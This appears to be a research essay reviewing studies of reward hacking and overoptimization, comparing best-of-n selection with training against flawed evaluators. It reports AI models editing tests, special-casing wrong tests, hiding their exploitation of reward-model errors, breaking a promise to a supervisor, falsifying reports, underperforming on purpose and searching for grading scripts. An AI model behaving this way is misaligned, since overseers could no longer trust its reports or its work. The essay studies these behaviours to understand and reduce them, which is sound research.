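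With one candidate, the value function plays no part at run time. The trained policy solves about a third of the tasks and the imitating policy none, so the trained policy clearly learned something useful in training. With more candidates, both improve and then level off or decline, the trained policy after 4 candidates and the imitating one after 16. If the effects of searching in training and at run time add up, a policy that has already been trained against the value function should reach its limit with fewer candidates, which roughly matches the table. The results vary by up to 10 points between runs, so the exact peaks are uncertain.

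The decline was clearer on another task, moving two cubes. The success rate of run-time ranking rose from 5% with one candidate to 77% with four, then fell to 62% with 32. Lin and colleagues think that larger batches contain more unusual actions, which the value function overrates. Keeping the proposals close to the data delays this problem but does not remove it.

### Inputs unlike the training data

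The reader who commented on Millidge's essay thought a comparison on unfamiliar inputs would be more interesting, but Gao and colleagues did not test such inputs.

The closest study is by Park and colleagues, who examined how much it matters that a robot's small mistakes soon lead it into situations that are not in its training data. They let trained policies keep learning from new experience on six tasks and compared the policies' actions with an expert's. In many of the tasks, the policies got no better in situations from the original data, where they were apparently already about as good as they could get, and improved only in situations they reached by themselves. Accuracy in those new situations was also the best predictor of overall performance.

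The researchers then used the value function again at run time. Before each action, the agent moved its planned action a small step in the direction that most increased the estimated value. The new action is a + η · ∇Q(s, a), where a is the planned action, s is the situation, Q is the value function, η is the step size, and the gradient is taken with respect to a. This needs one extra line of code and no retraining. Across eight tasks, this method often did considerably better than the trained policy alone, and better than picking the best of several proposals.

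This supports part of Millidge's account. The policy had learned what the value function recommended in familiar situations, but not how to apply it in new ones, where the value function still had useful information. Removing the evaluator hurt performance. The result is less informative about safety, because a small step away from a sensible action is a very mild search. It doesn't show what would happen if the agent looked for the highest-valued action anywhere.

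Evidence from image generators is mixed. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) compares trained versions of the image generator SD3.5-M with best-of-n from the untrained version, on prompts held out from training. The gains from training shrank or reversed at large n. Another team, using the same generator on a standard benchmark, concluded that one image from the trained model was at least as good as the best of many from the untrained one.

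Success rates and image scores alone can't show why a policy does badly on unfamiliar inputs. As the same reader pointed out, the policy may be exploiting its evaluator or it may have generalized poorly, and telling these apart would take a gold standard that remains reliable on those inputs too.

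## Which of the evaluator's errors a policy learns

Overoptimization curves like Gao and colleagues' combine the effects of all a reward model's errors, so they can't show which errors the policy has learned. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study the errors separately in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They find that an error's effect depends on both its size and how often the base policy writes the misjudged answer.

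### How an answer gains probability

Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible answer. An answer's probability is e raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of these powers over all answers. Write π(y) for the probability of answer y, θ_y for its logit, r(y) for its proxy score and V for the policy's average proxy score. Raising θ_y slightly makes y more likely, at a rate of π(y)(1 − π(y)), and makes every other answer z less likely, at a rate of π(y)π(z). Multiplying these changes by the scores and adding them up gives the effect on the average:

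∂V/∂θ_y = π(y) · (r(y) − V)

Policy-gradient training changes each answer's logit at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. If the policy rarely writes an answer, that answer's logit rises slowly, however high its score.

In the three-answer example, V starts at 0.301. The good answer's logit grows at 0.6 × 0.199, or about 0.12, and the exploit's at 0.001 × 0.699, or about 0.0007. The good answer's logit grows about 170 times faster, even though the exploit has the higher score. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the exploit at first becomes less likely.

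Solving these equations without a KL penalty gives the following course of training. (At a learning rate of 0.1, ten updates make one unit of time.)

| Training time | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.02% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 0.003% |
| 70,000 | over 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The good answer soon displaces the poor one. The average score is then almost exactly 0.5, the same as the good answer's score, so the good answer has almost no advantage left. The exploit still has an advantage of about 0.5, but the policy writes it as rarely as once in 35,000 answers, so its logit hardly moves. The exploit takes over at around time 80,000, rising from 1% to 50% of answers in only about 110 units of time.

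If the developers stopped training at any point up to time 70,000, their policy would produce the exploit less often than the base policy did. Best-of-100 sampling with the same reward model would return the exploit 9.5% of the time. An exploit that started out ten times rarer would take about 100 times as long to take over.

### Errors on rare answers

Shang and colleagues prove a general result about rare answers. Take two reward functions that disagree only on a certain set of answers, and train a copy of the same base policy on each. Up to time T, the trained policies differ by at most ε if the base policy's total probability for the disputed answers is no more than

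2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

Here ε is a total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. Δ is the largest disagreement between the two scores. B is the length of the longest vector the policy uses to represent an answer, and it equals 1 if every answer has its own logit.

Scores in their setting run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible error is 2. If the error is 2, B is 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, the disputed answers must start with a probability of at most 0.01 · exp(−10T). This limit is about one in 2.2 million for T = 1 and about two in 100 billion for T = 2.

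The proof uses the fact that an answer's effect on the gradient is proportional to its probability. While the disputed answers are rare, both reward functions push the policy in nearly the same direction, and the disputed answers can gain probability only slowly. The small differences can still compound, so the bound tightens exponentially with time. The result assumes exact gradients, which include every answer, so it doesn't depend on training failing to sample the rare ones.

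The theorem proves that there is a safe period, but its bound is very conservative and so is little use for estimating how long that period lasts. In the three-answer example, the bound guarantees a difference of at most 0.01 only until time 0.23, but the exploit stays below 1% until almost time 80,000.

### What happens if training never stops

With exact gradients, a separate logit for each answer and no KL penalty, the policy's proxy score converges to the maximum as training continues. Jincheng Mei and colleagues proved a convergence guarantee for this kind of training in 2020, and other guarantees have followed. Shang and colleagues note that these guarantees depend on the lowest probability the top-scoring answer has at any point in training. That probability can fall arbitrarily low if mediocre answers gain probability first, as the good answer did in the example.

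They also prove how much this can delay training. Let p be the initial probability of the top-scoring answer, which may be an exploit. If no mediocre answer slows training, the time to reach the top-scoring answer grows no faster than 1/p. If there is a more common answer with a middling score, the time grows at least as fast as 1/p^(14/13), under certain conditions on the starting probabilities.

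If this idealized process runs forever, the claim that moving the evaluator into training changes only the timing is true. The policy will eventually converge to any bad answer that an error gives the highest score. But after any fixed amount of training, some errors will have been too rare to affect the policy, so a policy released then won't have learned them, although best-of-n with enough draws would still find them. With a KL penalty, the policy converges instead to the optimum derived earlier.

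This offers developers limited reassurance, because they may have no way of knowing how long the safe period lasts. In the example, the average proxy score stays at about 0.5 for most of the run, so training would look finished long before the exploit took over.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by whether they speed up or slow down the rise in the true score. The same errors can have quite different effects when the reward model selects answers at run time:

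| Error | Effect in training | Effect on best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to produce it | It beats the best answer whenever it is drawn |
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one, but the base policy almost never writes it | Benign for a limited time | It wins once n is large enough to include it |
| A bad answer scores above the policy's average but below the best answer, and is more common than the best answer | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it | It wins only if nothing better is drawn, so a larger n helps |
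| A bad answer has the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Benign: it generally loses probability anyway | It wins only if every other draw scores lower still |
| A mediocre answer scores too low, and is more common than the best answer | Beneficial: the policy moves straight to the best answer | It may lose to worse answers if the best one is not drawn |

The most surprising kind of error is one that helps training. In one simulation, the best answer scored 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. With these correct scores, the policy put almost all its probability on the mediocre answer and stayed there for a long time. With the mediocre answer wrongly scored −1 as well, the policy went directly to the best answer. At run time the same error could only do harm, because the selector would reject the mediocre answer even when it was the best available.

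Another experiment tested partial credit on a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt came with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint the response met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. If one constraint was noticeably easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach both. This did not always happen, and in some cases partial credit worked where the stricter reward failed. Partial credit is harmless for best-of-n here, because a response that meets both constraints still scores highest.

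The categories are less useful for predicting which reward model will train a policy well. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each. They compared the usual accuracy measure with one that ignores a ranking mistake if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted the gains from training better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to answers that the policy rarely writes did not consistently improve the predictions, so errors on rare answers were apparently not the main reason they were poor.

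### Errors that spread between answers

The theory makes three main simplifications. It covers a single prompt, assumes exact gradients instead of estimates from samples, and uses a policy much simpler than a neural network. In this simple policy, each answer has a fixed vector of features φ(y), and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the weights. Answers with similar features then affect each other:

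rate of change of y's logit = Σ_z π(z) · (r(z) − V) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

The sum includes y itself. If the exploit's features overlap slightly with the good answer's, with an inner product of 0.01, rewarding the good answer adds about 0.0012 to the growth rate of the exploit's logit, more than the 0.0007 that comes from the exploit's own score.

The exploit would become more likely even if the reward model scored it correctly. A policy may become more inclined to produce a bad answer because training rewarded a similar good one. The theorem about rare answers doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that correcting those answers' scores would make little difference.

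Some errors, by contrast, affect many common answers. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to propose and refine possible biases of Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. On questions about political opinions, the reward model often preferred answers with three spaces between words. On questions about made-up events, it preferred answers that added specific false details, while a stronger model preferred those answers only 16% of the time.

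A base policy almost never triple-spaces a whole answer, but language models often invent details. The theory therefore predicts that ordinary training would teach a policy to exploit the evaluator's bias toward invented details much sooner than its bias toward triple spacing. This fits the clinical-notes experiment, in which some notes already contained invented vital signs before training made them common. The prediction about spacing could fail if a single extra space raised the score, because training could then reach triple spacing in small steps.

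Making an exploit more common at the start of training should help a policy learn it. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, Qwen models learned to exploit the graders very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. Model families may also differ for other reasons. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable graders, one Llama model resisted learning such exploits even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

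### Training on random and wrong rewards

If rewards are random, every answer has the same expected reward, so every expected advantage is zero and the exact-gradient theory predicts no change. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training on correct rewards raised it 29.1 points.

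They also collected questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded it for giving that answer. Accuracy still rose by 24.1 points. They suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still reinforced mostly sound reasoning, and that the model also had to produce a readable final answer to earn the reward.

At run time, these evaluators would have left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Best-of-n with a coin toss picks an answer at random, whatever the value of n. An evaluator that favors a particular wrong answer would select it whenever it appeared among the draws. If the model gave that answer 30% of the time, best-of-16 would return it 99.7% of the time.

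Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of the Llama models they tried, and random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

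Shao and colleagues attribute the rise in code to clipping, a rule that limits how much the training algorithm can change a token's probability before it draws new answers. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but a token at 90% is unaffected because its probability can't exceed 100%. Random increases and decreases then favor what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, results depended on chance and the consistent rise disappeared.

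Other researchers doubt that the model learned anything useful. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. A Llama model completed 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any. They then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, and it improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. They conclude that random rewards had mainly helped the model recall answers it had seen before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this with an analysis of the layers that switch a model from reasoning to memorized answers.

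Memorization probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500, but not every result of this kind. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, this time with an OLMo model. They compared two versions of the model, one from the end of its general training and one from soon after it started training on a more specialized mix of data. Both then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards.

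When trained on answers written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 0.6. The later version's best run, which was not typical, went from 13.5% to 80%, while the earlier version never finished above 9.5%. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the model that learned from them. A run-time selector with the same answers and scores would make the same choices whichever version it was serving.

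In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a math problem, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. A reward unrelated to correctness can evidently change a policy greatly, and the starting model and the prompt help determine how. So checking an evaluator for errors is not enough to predict the effect of training on it.

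### Learning to hack from honest answers

A policy can also learn bad behavior from an evaluator that makes no mistakes. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on programming problems. Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by treating the wrong test as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

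The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem, used a language model to filter out the hacks, then checked the rest by hand and removed two or three that the filter had missed. This left 146 honest solutions with the model's written reasoning. They then trained the model on these, but removed the instruction to pass the tests from the prompts.

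On new problems of the same type, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained entirely on hacks with the original instruction left in. Training on the honest solutions without changing the prompts reduced hacking.

The likely cause is the reasoning. In half of the honest solutions, the model mentioned the tests in its reasoning, and in 32% it said it intended to pass them. In one, it considered building in the wrong results but decided to write the correct logic first. Training reinforced this kind of thinking along with the honest code. Training on the code alone would have been the obvious way to test this explanation, but the researchers did not do so.

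Turner, who supervised the work, considers the result a success for the view that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. One reader replied that training favors the easiest way to make the same text more likely, which may not be the thinking that originally produced it. The experiment can't settle this, because the suspicious reasoning was part of the text the model learned to write.

The result also depends on the starting model. The same data made GPT-4o hack more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less. All the models still hacked more than they did when trained on the same data with the original prompts. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They used supervised fine-tuning and changed the prompt, a step that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't include.

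The same filter would have worked well at run time. If each solution had an independent 28% chance of being a hack, all ten draws would be hacks only about three times in a million. In all other cases, a perfect filter could return an honest program, and the suspicious reasoning behind it would not affect the next request. In this case, using an accurate evaluator in training instead of at run time made the system worse.

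### Changing only the training prompt

Developers can also use the prompt to make training safer. In inoculation prompting, they train a model on examples of a bad behavior but add an instruction that asks for that behavior. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this can suppress the behavior in normal use, when the prompt no longer includes the instruction.

The proposed explanation is that the instruction already makes the behavior likely, which leaves the model less to learn. In the simple policy with a separate logit for each answer, a training example raises its answer's logit in proportion to 1 − π(y), where π(y) is the policy's probability of giving that answer. This factor falls from 0.99 to 0.1 if an instruction raises the probability from 1% to 90%. The model may also learn to behave badly only when it sees such an instruction.

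Instructions that did not describe the behavior had no such effect. The protection was incomplete, because models that had learned broadly harmful behavior in this way still very occasionally showed it without the instruction. These experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the method works when a policy learns from rewards.

A related method, recontextualization, reverses the prompt change that taught GPT-4o-mini to hack. Developers generate answers with a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then train the model as if it had written them in reply to a prompt that allows misbehavior. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that this kept models from learning to write special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwrite grading code, or flatter users, even though the flawed rewards or labels were unchanged.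 *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming*, a post about the method, describes using it during reinforcement learning.

Changing the training prompt would not protect a system that still used the flawed evaluator at run time. Suppose the evaluator returns any program that passes all the tests, even a hack. If each draw had a 28% chance of being a hack, best-of-10 would return a hack about 96% of the time. If better training cut that chance to 5%, best-of-10 would still return a hack 40% of the time, compared with 5% for the policy running alone.

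## Whether trained policies act on beliefs about their grader

A policy that has learned to hack may be following a fixed habit, or it may be working out what its grader would reward. If it is working this out, its behavior should change when it learns something new about its grader. The same test applies to the policies that put chocolate in every recipe.

Two groups of researchers have tested whether trained policies act on beliefs about their grader by training language models on invented facts about graders. In these experiments, a model "believes" a claim if it answers questions and acts as though the claim were true.

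### Teaching a model about fictional errors

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) describes a model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, deliberately trained to pursue high reward-model scores. They wanted to see whether other researchers could discover a model's hidden aim.

They began by inventing 52 errors that reward models might make, including the preference for chocolate in recipes, a liking for an unidiomatic way of naming variables in Python, and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. A language model wrote about 520,000 documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a fictional Oxford study that had found these errors in reward models across the industry. The documents made clear that users disliked the results.

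The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to predict the text of these documents. On multiple-choice questions about the study, the average probability it gave to the correct answer rose from 42% to 90%. This training taught the model about the errors, but it hardly exploited them at this stage.

The next stage taught the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors. The researchers told it to maximize its reward-model score and let it plan each answer in hidden notes. They then deleted the instruction and the notes and trained the model on about 74,000 of the answers, leaving out any where one of the other five errors could have applied. A short run of reinforcement learning followed, in which another language model awarded points for each of the 47 errors an answer exploited. Answers that mentioned reward-model errors lost many points, so the model also learned to hide what it was doing.

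### Held-out errors and new ones

Marks and colleagues wanted to train a "reward-model sycophant", a model that does whatever it believes reward models rate highly. A model that merely repeats rewarded behavior would exploit only the 47 errors, but a sycophant should also adopt a behavior it has only read about.

In one of two measurements, the researchers gave the model ordinary requests and counted how often it exploited one of the five held-out errors when it had the opportunity. The rate was 17% for the original Haiku, 20% after training on the documents about reward models, and 45% at the end of training. A copy that skipped the documents but went through the rest of the training reached only 20%. Most of the increase therefore depended on the documents, and practice at odd behavior was not enough to produce it.

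This comparison is imperfect because the filter missed a few training answers that exploited held-out errors. The researchers also trained a version without those answers, using only the documents and reinforcement learning, and it still learned to exploit held-out errors more often. Even in that version, reinforcement learning could have rewarded an answer that happened to combine a held-out error with a trained one.

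The other measurement used errors that the model had never encountered in training. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favored, for example, unnecessary blocks of code. The model then answered a question about a different article, and the researchers checked whether its answer included such a block.

A model might do this just because it is suggestible, so the researchers also tested articles that attributed the same preference to other groups, such as mathematicians. The score was the rate of the behavior when the article was about reward models, minus the average rate for the other groups. The score was near zero before the model learned to exploit errors and rose during that training. It also rose somewhat in the copy that had never seen the documents, and the researchers could not explain this rise.

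A later replication that set out to build this disposition had mixed results. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B the same documents, then trained it on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. It learned to exploit the held-out errors too. But when an error appeared only in the prompt, the model favored reward models over other groups only slightly more than before, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. The corresponding increase for Haiku was 11 percentage points. When the team trained on the high-scoring answers alone, the model exploited the held-out errors less than it had with just the documents.

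Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the Llama model with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into separate signals. One signal was active when the model recommended movies nobody had asked for, wrote whole numbers with decimals, or inserted the population of a country. It was also active when the model read the fictional documents, which suggests that the behaviors share a source. But the signal was also active on chemistry and other technical text, so its meaning is uncertain.

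The two experiments show that a policy can learn to act on beliefs about its evaluator and keep doing so with no evaluator present. They don't show how often this happens by accident, because few developers would train a model on half a million documents about its evaluator's faults and then reward it for exploiting nearly all of those faults.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the same disposition in models that nobody had trained to have it. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's beliefs about what a grader rewards influence its behavior. The definition applies whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

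The simplest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may recognize this as a test. In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and users as a test and wrote its code in the style users preferred. The team therefore used fictional documents to teach models the beliefs, as Marks and colleagues had done.

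The experiments used features of computer code that are mostly a matter of taste, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, or whether to build a list in one compact expression (a "comprehension") or in a loop. Early versions, which taught a model only one party's preference, did not work. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal was to help users might adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users liked it too.

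The solution was to make the grader disagree with someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The other copy learns the reverse. For a feature f, its opposite ¬f, a grader G and a rival authority D, the measurement is:

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

R is the share of outputs that have the feature. The first term comes from the copy that believes the grader wants f, and the second from the copy that believes the rival wants it. A model that always obeys the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always obeys the rival has −100. A model that writes comprehensions 70% of the time regardless of what it has read has a gap of zero.

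The rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which served as a control because it should have little effect on the code a model writes. Each copy was trained on about 4,600 documents for each side, matched in total length. The documents described what the authorities preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model might have imitated that behavior.

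When averaging over several features, the researchers replaced R with its log-odds, the natural logarithm of R/(1 − R). This gives more weight to small rises in features that are already common, since they have little room to increase. A rise from 90% to about 93% of outputs counts the same as a rise from 50% to 60%.

### Checking the measurement

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models with known aims. They trained three versions of OpenAI's openly released model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers think they trained this version too weakly, because the original model also favored the grader and the training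 had moved it toward users.

A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on programming tasks that counted as solved if the tests passed. Both had learned to edit the tests. These are the gaps in the grader's favor for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the three rivals:

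| Model | Original | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents did not mention editing tests, and a preference for comprehensions is unrelated to it. If the models had learned only to edit tests, their coding style should not have become so much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. This is some of the best evidence that training against a flawed evaluator can make a policy more sensitive to evaluators' preferences in general. Separately, Redwood had the impression that its gpt-oss model had become more strongly reward-seeking than its Kimi model.

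The Kimi result is less secure. Each measured rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy, and when the researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, the rates varied by four to six points. Those five runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more. Kimi's gaps were also small or negative on one of the other sets of tasks. The 53-point increase for gpt-oss-120b is much too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

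### Changes during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

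On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the probability of an increase at nearly 100% for each pairing. The gap changed much less when two other authorities opposed each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later model had not simply become more obedient to whatever it had read.

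The rise was clear on short Python problems, but on coding tasks that also posed an ethical dilemma, the probability of an increase was only 17% when users opposed the grader. These results come from one training run of one model.

The most worrying result concerns honesty. In one task, the model needs a restricted file-editing tool, and can get access only by promising a supervisor that it will never use it. The researchers taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which each copy broke the promise:

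| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one reasoning trace, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that tests normally determine its score, made the promise and broke it. The same pattern appeared on a second task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

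The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87% is not evidence that the documents taught it to lie. The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task changed the model's behavior little, while the opposite belief made it far more honest. These results fit a model that already assumed finishing the task was what counted. Good behavior in such a model may therefore depend on the belief that somebody is grading for it.

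These documents described situations much like the test, so the honesty result required less generalization than the results on coding style. Turner's prediction about reward-seeking would fail only if a system tried to influence the reward signal itself. The honesty result doesn't refute it, because a model that breaks a promise in order to pass some tests is not trying to influence that signal.

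### Reasoning about graders without prompting

Models also bring up graders without having been taught about them. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the situation described to the model. Similarly, a player of a tabletop game may choose a character's move using knowledge the character could not have.

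In one test, the model has to give a safety board a copy of answers it had already submitted in private. The late o3 checkpoint considered lying, then wondered whether a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers. In a programming task that can't be solved honestly, the checkpoint tried to guess what hidden tests would check.

Metagaming became more common during o3's capability training, on both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. A narrower kind, in which the model recognizes that it is in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although the training included no such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the general increase, because in the test about falsifying reports, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

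Metagaming doesn't imply reward-seeking. A model can reason about its grader without acting on that reasoning, and it may guess wrongly what the grader rewards. In the test with the safety board, the late checkpoint reasoned about a much wider range of possible rewards than the early one but misbehaved about as often.

Anthropic has found related signs in later models. Højmark and colleagues cite its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports tests of that model. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the network represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this distinction grew during training. Suppressing the network's representation of a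 grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward.

Anthropic added in the Fable 5 card that the changes were mainly in style and presentation, and that the representations were less active in ordinary use than in the relevant training environments. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their work, describe these as findings about grader awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

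### Whether the reasoning is only a habit

A model's talk about graders could be a habit. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever text comes before a high score, so a model might learn to write about hidden tests without this affecting what it does. OpenAI's results for the safety-board test are consistent with that, because the reasoning changed but the misbehavior did not.

Other results are harder to explain as a habit. OpenAI ran two versions of a test in which the model answers questions and learns that its score may block its deployment. In one version a high score blocks deployment, which gives the model a reason to underperform, and in the other a low score does. Reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly over training only in the version with a reason to underperform, whereas a verbal tic should have increased in both. The o3 checkpoints also sometimes searched their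 working environment for a grading script. The gap that Højmark and colleagues measure depends only on what the model does, not on what it writes about graders.

One critic of this research distinguishes reflexes, which stay the same whatever the model learns, from flexible pursuit of reward, which adapts. The critic uses recent models daily for programming and finds they mostly do what the user wants and don't look for a grader. Their annoying habits, such as certain turns of phrase, persist even after the user has made clear that those habits are unwelcome. A model seeking the approval of the user, or of any judge it imagined in the user's place, would drop them.

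A member of the OpenAI and Apollo team replied that other people do see models cheat in everyday programming. The critic accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants in some settings, and thought the question was which ones. The two therefore disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggested. Højmark and colleagues also assume that a model may seek reward on some kinds of input and not others. They chose programming tasks because they expected reward-seeking to be strongest there.

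A model that appears helpful may be guessing what a grader wants. If its training included graders with long, sensible lists of criteria, the easiest way to satisfy an unknown grader might be to do what the user asked. An observer could not distinguish this from a sincere wish to help by watching the model in ordinary use.

### Whether the documents work in other ways

Fine-tuning on thousands of documents can change a model in ways unrelated to its beliefs about graders. The two-copy design controls for some of these effects because both copies read about the same two features and the same two authorities. If the documents merely made comprehensions more familiar, for example, they would do so for both copies.

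The documents about graders might also be easier to believe than the others. An automatic grader could plausibly check quotation marks, but it would be rather odd for OpenAI's leadership to have strong feelings about them. This difference in plausibility could inflate the gap at any one checkpoint, but it explains the rise during training only if it also grew. When the researchers asked the checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were, the late one gave somewhat lower ratings than the early one for all the authorities, which doesn't suggest that the grader documents became more believable relative to the others.

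Recall is a more serious problem. The late checkpoint mentioned the fictional facts in its reasoning more often than the early one, even in answers of similar length. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers that recalled at least one authority's preference correctly and confused none. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each pairing with the grader. But on the ten task sets they had added to their original four, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. An answer could also qualify by recalling only the grader's preference, so the check can't rule out that the later model more often remembered what the grader wanted and forgot what the rival wanted.

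That would weaken the claim that the model weighs the two and follows the grader. It would still count as reward-seeking under the researchers' definition, because the model's beliefs about the grader would influence its behavior. The researchers acknowledge that they did not use a broad range of unrelated prompts to compare the models before and after fine-tuning.

### Whether released models do the same

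The o3 checkpoints never reached users. OpenAI trained the model further for safety and alignment before releasing it, and OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the released version on several tests:

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Falsifying reports | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

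The further training almost eliminated both the reasoning and the bad behavior in one test and left the reasoning nearly unchanged in another. In a third, both increased. Even the large improvement is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned to report honestly for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI was still working on ways to distinguish these explanations.

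Models rarely metagame in writing in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates are reassuring only about reasoning that a model writes down. The two open models differed greatly on the behavioral measure, though both had already been through their developers' full training. The original gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points in the grader's favor, and the original Kimi K2.5 had almost none. Further training evidently does not always remove reward-seeking, but a released model can show little of it.

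### The real evaluator's errors or the model's guesses

In all the behavioral tests, no evaluator chose among the policy's outputs, yet the policy's beliefs about evaluators still affected its behavior. This is good evidence that something like an evaluator can remain in a policy after training. The evidence that ordinary capability training strengthens it is more limited, because it comes mainly from one run of o3.

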